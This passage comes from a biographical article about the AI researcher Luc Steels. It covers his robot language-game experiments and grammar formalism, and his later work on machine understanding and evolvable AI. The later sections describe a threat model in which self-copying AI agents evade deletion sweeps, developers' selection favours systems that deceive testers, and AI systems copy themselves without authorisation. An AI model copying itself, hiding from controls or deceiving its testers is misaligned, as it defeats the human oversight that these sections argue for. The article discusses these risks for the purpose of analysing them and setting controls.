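The first run opened at the *Laboratorium* exhibition in Antwerp on 27 June 1999 and lasted until 3 October. Steels and colleagues report about 400,000 games and a population that grew to just under 2,000 agents. The agents created 8,000 words and 500 concepts, but a core of about 100 words was enough for most scenes. The eight most important words were for colours and positions. Their paper gives no overall success rate for the public run, but the shared vocabulary appeared within days and survived as new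 agents kept joining. In the second run, in 2000, too many agents joined at the start, and a common language formed only after a difficult period.

The public experiment was an imperfect test of whether a vocabulary can arise without anyone supplying it. Visitors to the website could launch agents and teach them words, so the vocabulary was not entirely the agents' own. Simulations without human participants are cleaner evidence. In one with 20 agents, the vocabulary survived when a new agent replaced an old one every 100 games, but collapsed when this happened every ten games. In another, no language formed while pointing was very unreliable, although an existing language could survive the same level of error. This does not quite fit the result with the real cameras, where badly calibrated pointing destroyed a vocabulary already in use. Steels and colleagues don't explain the difference.

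The project drew on both of Steels's laboratories. Tony Belpaeme built the camera for the first prototype in Brussels, and Joris Van Looveren worked on that prototype with Steels. Frédéric Kaplan and Angus McIntyre were his closest collaborators on the public version in Paris.

### Sounds, bodies and grammar

The Talking Heads recognised each other's words perfectly because the designers had given them that ability. Two of Steels's doctoral students, Bart de Boer and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, studied how a population could come to share speech sounds. They gave agents a simple vocal apparatus and a sense of hearing. De Boer's agents arrived at a common set of vowels by imitating each other.

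Other experiments had physical robots play the games. Oudeyer and Kaplan used AIBO to study how turn-taking and the use of symbols might begin. From about 2004 a new team in Paris worked with QRIO. Even naming is harder for a physical robot, because it has to work out whether views from two sides show the same object. An object on one robot's left may also be on another's right. Martin Loetzsch and Michael Spranger worked with Steels on language for space and for actions, and Spranger wrote a book on language for space.

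Robots can share a word for a colour without having identical concepts of it. Belpaeme studied colour language with Steels, and *A Practical Guide to Studying Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games* (Nevens, Van Eecke and Beuls, 2019) describes a later version of the game for two small humanoid robots and a set of toy monsters. The speaker's camera measures a green monster as (7, 246, 9) on three colour scales. The speaker stores this as the typical example of a new category and invents the word "fusemo" for it. The hearer's camera measures the same monster as (5, 243, 2), so the hearer builds a slightly different category and links it to the same word. After each success, both robots move their typical example a little towards the colour they have just seen. They never exchange the numbers, but their categories become similar enough for them to use the word successfully.

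All these words are single labels. In the Talking Heads experiment, "malewina" could mean "high up, far left and not very red", but no part of the word stood for any part of that meaning. Such a language would need a separate label for every event it describes. Fluid Construction Grammar, which Steels and his colleagues have developed since about 2000, lets agents represent and use grammar. Its units are constructions, pairings of form and meaning that range from a word to a sentence pattern. One construction might link a particular noun ending to the role of the person who acts. An agent uses the same constructions to speak and to understand, an aim Steels already had in his 1977 thesis. Remi van Trijp used the system to study how case markers could emerge, which took Steels's group back to the subject of his earliest papers. Katrien Beuls did the same for agreement, as when a verb changes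 its form to match its subject. Researchers can use the formalism to state a hypothesis about the origin of grammar precisely enough to run it on a population of agents, though the formalism does not itself explain that origin.

### What the designers put in

The agents start without words, but Steels's group scripted the game they play and made them willing to cooperate. This is the main objection to the experiments, because two creatures that already take turns, attend to the same object and want to be understood have arguably solved the hardest part of the problem.

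Steels and colleagues concede that they programmed in both the scripts and the cooperation, and they call the emergence of shared scripts an open problem. They explain that other researchers were already studying how cooperation evolves, and that they were asking how a vocabulary forms, not why anyone would want one. They also argue that the abilities they assumed are modest and could have evolved for other purposes. For instance, an animal that links places with food already needs a two-way memory like the one that links words with meanings. The experiments also worked without several things that other theories require, including innate concepts and the ability to reason about another agent's mind.

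This is a fair defence, but it narrows the result. The experiments show that a vocabulary can form once a cooperative game exists, and they identify some conditions under which one fails to form, but they cannot show that human vocabulary formed in the same way. In the book, Steels compares his models to aerodynamics, which helps to explain how birds fly but is not a theory of birds in particular. In their joint paper, he and his colleagues go beyond their evidence by saying that the same factors must have been in place when human language began.

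### Barcelona

Steels next became a research professor in Barcelona, a post that ICREA's *Steels, Luc* dates from 1 September 2011. Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *Scientific Community Contributions* explains that his earlier experiments had relied only on cultural evolution, in which words change but the agents' mental equipment stays the same. In Barcelona he wanted to add biological evolution, to study where the abilities that language needs might come from.

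Steels told TU Delft that he joined an institute of evolutionary biology to become a student again and learn how biologists think, as he had once learned from computer scientists at MIT. He also wanted to work closely with Eörs Szathmáry, a leading evolutionary biologist. In 2016 the two published a paper that treats Fluid Construction Grammar as a biological system, and in 2026 they wrote together again, about AI systems that evolve.

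At least some of this work used biological ideas to explain culture and did not address the biological evolution of the mind. Steels described the approach in a project for the Wissenschaftskolleg, an institute for advanced study in Berlin, where he was a fellow in 2015–16. He treats the construction as the unit of evolution. Constructions persist because speakers remember them and others learn them. They vary because learners must guess the rules behind what they hear, and because speakers extend old patterns to new uses. They survive if they help people understand each other or save mental effort. The process never stops, because word endings and other markers wear away through use and speakers then find new ways to express what was lost.

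Steels describes cycles of boom and bust throughout these years, with teams forming, losing their funding and dispersing. European projects paid for the group that began around 2004, but a "major collapse" followed in about 2009. In 2014 he had a few young researchers in Barcelona, Paris and Brussels, and called their funding precarious.

A few years later Steels told TU Delft that language evolution was "on the back burner" for lack of money. He thought the move from words to grammar had made the research impossible to fund, because AI researchers did not see why they needed grammar, and linguists were not interested because people like Noam Chomsky believed that language does not evolve. He is more careful in his book, where he writes that Chomsky doubted that natural selection explained an innate ability to learn language. Some of his former students built their own laboratories, Belpaeme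 in Plymouth and Oudeyer in Bordeaux.

The professorship ended on 22 January 2022, the day Steels turned 70. His entry in ICREA's report for 2020 shows that his interests had already shifted from the origins of language to the problem of meaning in AI.

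## Machine understanding, evolving AI and his position today

Steels had worked on meaning for years before it became his main subject. In an interview from about 2015 with the Spanish magazine Jot Down, he called meaning the big limitation of AI. His example was Google Translate, which at the time matched small pieces of a text with pieces of texts that people had already translated and fitted the results together. Steels said that such a program processes a text without understanding what it is about.

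Translating "The bottle did not fit in the bag because it was too big" into French requires a feminine pronoun, because "it" refers to the bottle (*la bouteille*). If "big" becomes "small", the pronoun must be masculine, because "it" now refers to the bag (*le sac*). A person gets this right at once by imagining pushing the bottle into the bag, but a program that only matches pieces of text cannot do this. By understanding, Steels means roughly building a model of who and what is involved in a situation, how they relate and what could happen next. He uses "human-centric AI" for systems that understand situations in this way and can explain their decisions to people.

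In 2008 Steels had declared one part of the problem solved: how a symbol in a machine can mean something to the machine itself, and not only to the person who reads the output. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem. In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Steels argued that robots playing language games already had grounded symbols. They had bodies, sensors and their own stores of links between words and things, and nobody steered them once an experiment had started. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) criticises him for bypassing the philosophical problem instead of working through it, and remarks that the designers still built in the robots' abilities, even though they did not supply the meanings. Steels was right in a narrow sense, since his robots could pick out an object by its name without a person interpreting the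 word for them, but working out why a bottle will not fit into a bag takes far more than labelling it.

### Explicit models alongside data

Steels argued for explicit models in his interview with TU Delft, which seems to date from 2017. He welcomed deep learning, but thought that systems that only learn from data had serious weaknesses. A tiny change to a picture could make a program report an elephant where it had just recognised a flower. Such programs also predicted from past data, whereas people constantly use language in new ways. The programs could not explain their decisions either, at a time when AI was starting to influence who stayed in prison and who got a loan.

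Suppose a bank's program turns down a loan applicant. A neural network trained on past loans may produce only a score, while a program with an explicit model could report that repayments on the new loan and two existing debts would take more than half of the applicant's income. If one of those debts no longer exists, the applicant can say so, and the bank can correct the entry and run the program again.

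Steels did not want to return to the knowledge-based systems of the 1980s. He wanted to combine the two approaches but admitted that it was not obvious how. One difficulty is that an explicit model explains a decision only if it helped to make it. If a network makes the decision and a separate model then supplies a plausible reason, a loan applicant could correct the record cited in that reason and still be refused.

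### The Barcelona Declaration and two European projects

Steels also took these concerns into public policy. With Ramon López de Mántaras of CSIC, the Spanish national research council, he promoted the 2017 Barcelona Declaration for the Proper Development and Usage of Artificial Intelligence in Europe. Odycceus' *Invitation to B-debate, Barcelona 8 March 2017* (2017) announced it as the main outcome of a public debate that day. ICREA's list of his publications dates the journal version, in *AI Communications*, to 2018. According to Biocat's *Global experts agree on declaration for proper use and development*, anyone who designs, uses or implements AI was to commit to prudence, transparency, responsibility and reliability. The declaration also called for more European investment in AI.

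Some biographical accounts credit the declaration with influencing the EU's guidelines on AI. This is possible, because the declaration came before the European Commission's expert group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, and both include transparency, robustness and accountability. But many organisations drew up similar principles in those years, so the overlap does not show that the group drew on the declaration. A citation or testimony from one of the drafters would be better evidence.

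The scientific work continued in MUHAI (Meaning and Understanding in Human-centric AI), a project funded by the European Commission. One of its test cases was cooking recipes, which leave out details that readers must infer. For example, a reader told to "add the eggs" must infer that they go into the bowl without their shells. A second European project, VALAWAI (Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence), extends the idea to ethics. It aims to develop AI that can recognise which human values are at stake in a situation, such as a medical decision.

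MUHAI also helped to fund the book *History of Ideas in the Science of AI*, which Steels, the VUB mathematician Ann Dooms and Remi van Trijp published on 10 January 2026. Steels treats AI research as an ecosystem in which ideas spread, change, combine and disappear, sometimes to return decades later. Researchers in Brussels, for example, worked on neural networks in the 1980s, before interest faded and then revived. Dooms writes about the computer's origins in research on the foundations of mathematics and its use today to find connections between proven results. Van Trijp contrasts language, which constantly changes, with statistical models, which mainly capture its current state.

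According to VUB (2026), the three authors think the focus on generative AI endangers "epistemic diversity", the coexistence of different research traditions. They have a stake in this argument, because their research on grammar and meaning competes with generative AI for funding. But the history of neural networks supports their argument, since the approach that now dominates would not exist if everyone had abandoned it when it was out of favour.

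### Two earlier forecasts

The book's complaint also counts against one of Steels's own predictions. He told TU Delft that the wave of neural networks was overwhelming everything else, but that "you can predict that it will slow down". Instead, work on neural networks grew and led to the large language models behind today's generative AI.

His other forecast is harder to judge. In the Jot Down interview he said that people who expected artificial humanoids to take over in ten or twenty years were ignoring the problem of meaning. No takeover has happened, and the twenty years run until about 2035. But the lack of meaning has held AI back much less than he expected. Current language models handle the sentence about the bottle easily, although nobody wrote a model of bottles and bags for them. *AI wetenschappers en evolutionaire biologen waarschuwen voor autonome evolutie van AI* (KVAB, 2026),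 a Royal Flemish Academy press release about Steels's own work, describes AI agents that manage bank accounts and buy goods. Researchers still disagree about whether such systems understand anything. Steels's point about explanation has held up better, since nobody can yet fully explain why a large network gives a particular answer.

### How AI could evolve

That press release was about *Evolvable AI*, which Steels published on 20 April 2026 in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, with two evolutionary biologists from Budapest, Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry. Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith had written a well-known book about the "major transitions" in evolution, such as the one from single cells to many-celled bodies. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years. The new paper suggests that evolvable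 AI (eAI), AI that can undergo Darwinian evolution, might bring about another.

Its first premise is that things can evolve without genes or cells if they multiply, their copies inherit features with some variation, and some variants leave more copies than others. For example, an AI agent might copy its instructions to another computer with one line changed. If the change makes further copying more likely, that version becomes more common.

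AI could also evolve faster than living things. Animals do not pass on what they learn through their genes, but an agent could pass what it has learned to its copies. It could also borrow code from an unrelated system, or work out which change is likely to help instead of relying on random mutation. Steels calls the potential speed "deeply alarming" in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

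The argument then turns to who does the selecting. In a "breeder" setting, people decide what counts as success and which variants reproduce. Developers already work this way. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* mentions EvoPrompt, which improves a language model's instructions by repeatedly varying them and selecting among the results. In an "ecosystem" setting, nobody sets the goal, and a variant spreads simply because it is good at getting copied.

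The paper's evidence about ecosystems comes partly from Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago, in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Without anyone programming it, parasites evolved that skipped the demanding copying steps and took what they needed from their neighbours, their hosts evolved resistance, and further parasites exploited the first ones. According to the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, selfish replication in such settings "reliably" leads to cheating, parasitism and deception. Tierra supports this for programs that already replicate. But Ray built his programs to copy themselves, so Tierra doesn't show how soon AI agents might start doing so.

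### Why imperfect control can backfire

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that any imperfect control on reproduction selects for the ability to escape it. Suppose a security team repeatedly tries to delete a population of self-copying agents. Each sweep removes 99 per cent of the ordinary agents but only half of a rare variant that hides better, and all the survivors multiply at the same rate between sweeps. At the start there is one hidden agent for every 10,000 ordinary ones. Each sweep multiplies that ratio by 50, so there is one for every 200 after the first sweep and one for every four after the second. After the third, the hidden agents outnumber the ordinary ones by more than twelve to one. Antibiotics favour resistant bacteria in the same way.

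Human control could also weaken while people are still doing the selecting. Farmers have bred cows for milk and maize for bigger ears, traits that don't help the organism escape. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help a system deceive the people who test it.

The danger does not depend on human-level intelligence. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria had no aims when they filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to earlier life. Because AI and people depend on some of the same resources, the authors expect that an efficient self-replicating system will sooner or later divert some that people need to survive. The examples show that a replicator can do great harm without intelligence, but they are weaker support for "sooner or later", because many replicators,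 including rabies, have never come close to displacing their hosts.

The main recommendation is therefore that people keep "absolute and complete" central control of AI replication. A person would have to approve any step a system takes to deploy or host itself. Developers would track the origins of modified and merged models, as if these were genetic material, and regular testing would put deceptive systems at a disadvantage.

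Models that anyone can download will be hard to control completely because, as the paper points out, they are cheap to copy and modify. By its argument, partial control could then make matters worse. But that applies only once a population is replicating and varying, so it is also a reason to put the controls in place early.

### Boudry's objection and the reply

The Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but denies that it is close. In *The Selfish Machine*, he and Simon Friederich had compared the development of AI to the domestication of animals, in which people choose traits such as docility. The *PNAS* paper called this false reassurance, and Boudry defended the comparison in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

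Much of the dispute is about what counts as human control. The *PNAS* paper cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly rewrites coding agents and tests the new versions, as a sign that AI is moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents are used to produce new ones. He also argues that downloadable models are still under human selection even though thousands of people modify them, just as crops were when thousands of farmers bred them without a central plan. His argument is convincing as long as people get the traits they want, but less so if a variant spreads by misleading the people who choose it.

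In *Reply to Boudry*, published on 2 July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry appealed to the precautionary principle. They argued that when some experts think society could collapse, governments should act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They added that testers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and so may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also pointed out that AI systems have now copied themselves without authorisation, whereas their April paper had described known agents as incapable of full self-replication.

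The authors concede that this copying is not yet a consequence of evolution. For that, the copies would also have to inherit differences that affect which of them spread, without people making the choice. Boudry's description of today's AI therefore still holds, but one of the obstacles he could count on has weakened.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answered that the precautionary principle does not account for the harm of doing without a technology. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to more deaths from air pollution. Always following the most pessimistic expert also means never asking how likely that expert is to be right. On testing, he pointed out that breeders judged dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Yet he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, the measure that matters most to his opponents. They still disagree about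 urgency and about how much else governments should restrict.

### Measurable thresholds

A ban still needs a way to tell which systems it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but think it too vague for regulators. They propose to assess five properties of an AI system:

- whether it can copy itself or create new instances
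- whether changes to its instructions, memory or code persist in later versions
- whether it has ways to vary, such as rewriting or merging
- what selects between the variants, such as test scores, sales or success at evading controls
- what it can reach, such as browsers, cloud computers or robots.

The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly has the second, third and fourth of these. Its program also creates new agents, but people run it in a closed test environment, so the assessment would focus on whether an agent could start copies elsewhere. Rana and Singh also want developers to record each system's ancestry. Their thresholds are mostly rules, such as no unsupervised self-deployment, and they do not give a numerical threshold at which a system becomes evolvable enough to need controls.

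### Has Steels changed his mind?

In about 2015 Steels dismissed talk of an AI takeover. Commenting on a paper Steels co-wrote in 2026, Szathmáry said that eAI might "replace or at least dominate humans". The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because an argument based on examples like rabies, which understands nothing, need not address the problem of meaning. But the point about breeding AI for cognitive ability assumes that this ability will keep growing, which Steels once doubted was possible without meaning, and the paper does not explain what changed.

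His attitude to evolution has changed more clearly. At the end of the TU Delft interview, he predicted that AI would become too complex for people to engineer and that developers would have to switch to "self-developing systems" in constantly evolving ecosystems. He looked forward to this. He still thinks AI will inevitably use the power of evolution, but he now warns against open ecosystems. In the interview he spoke of "sound" ecosystems, so he may have had safeguards in mind even then.

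### Present role, honours and art

Steels is emeritus professor at the VUB, where he received the Willy Calewaert Chair of the humanist organisation deMens.nu. According to KVAB, he has been a member of its Class of Natural Sciences since 2009. It is unclear whether he still heads the class. VUB calls him the director of the class in an undated announcement. KVAB calls him only a member of the Academy in its press release of April 2026, but the release may not list every office he holds.

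Academia Europaea elected him in 2009. Its list of his other honours includes a best paper award at the European AI conference (1982), the King Albert I Medal (2004), a fellowship at the Wissenschaftskolleg in Berlin (2008–09, before his 2015–16 stay) and the CASYS Award in Liège (2009). In 2022 he received the Distinguished Service Award of EurAI, the association he had helped to found.

Steels has also commented on AI through art. He told TU Delft that people had begun to talk about AI in religious terms, with agents as angels and mind uploading as an afterlife. He wrote an opera about this because he thought nobody would read papers on it. VUB (2025) names two operas, *Casparo* and *Fausto*. At the 2025 Venice Architecture Biennale, he and the Japanese scientist and artist Takashi Ikegami showed *Am I a Strange Loop?*, in which visitors talked with the android ALTER3. The title refers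 to Douglas Hofstadter's theory that consciousness arises from a loop of self-reflection. ALTER3 produced its replies with a large language model, the kind of system whose understanding Steels has long questioned. It drew on its earlier conversations and could bring up subjects such as flooding in Venice.
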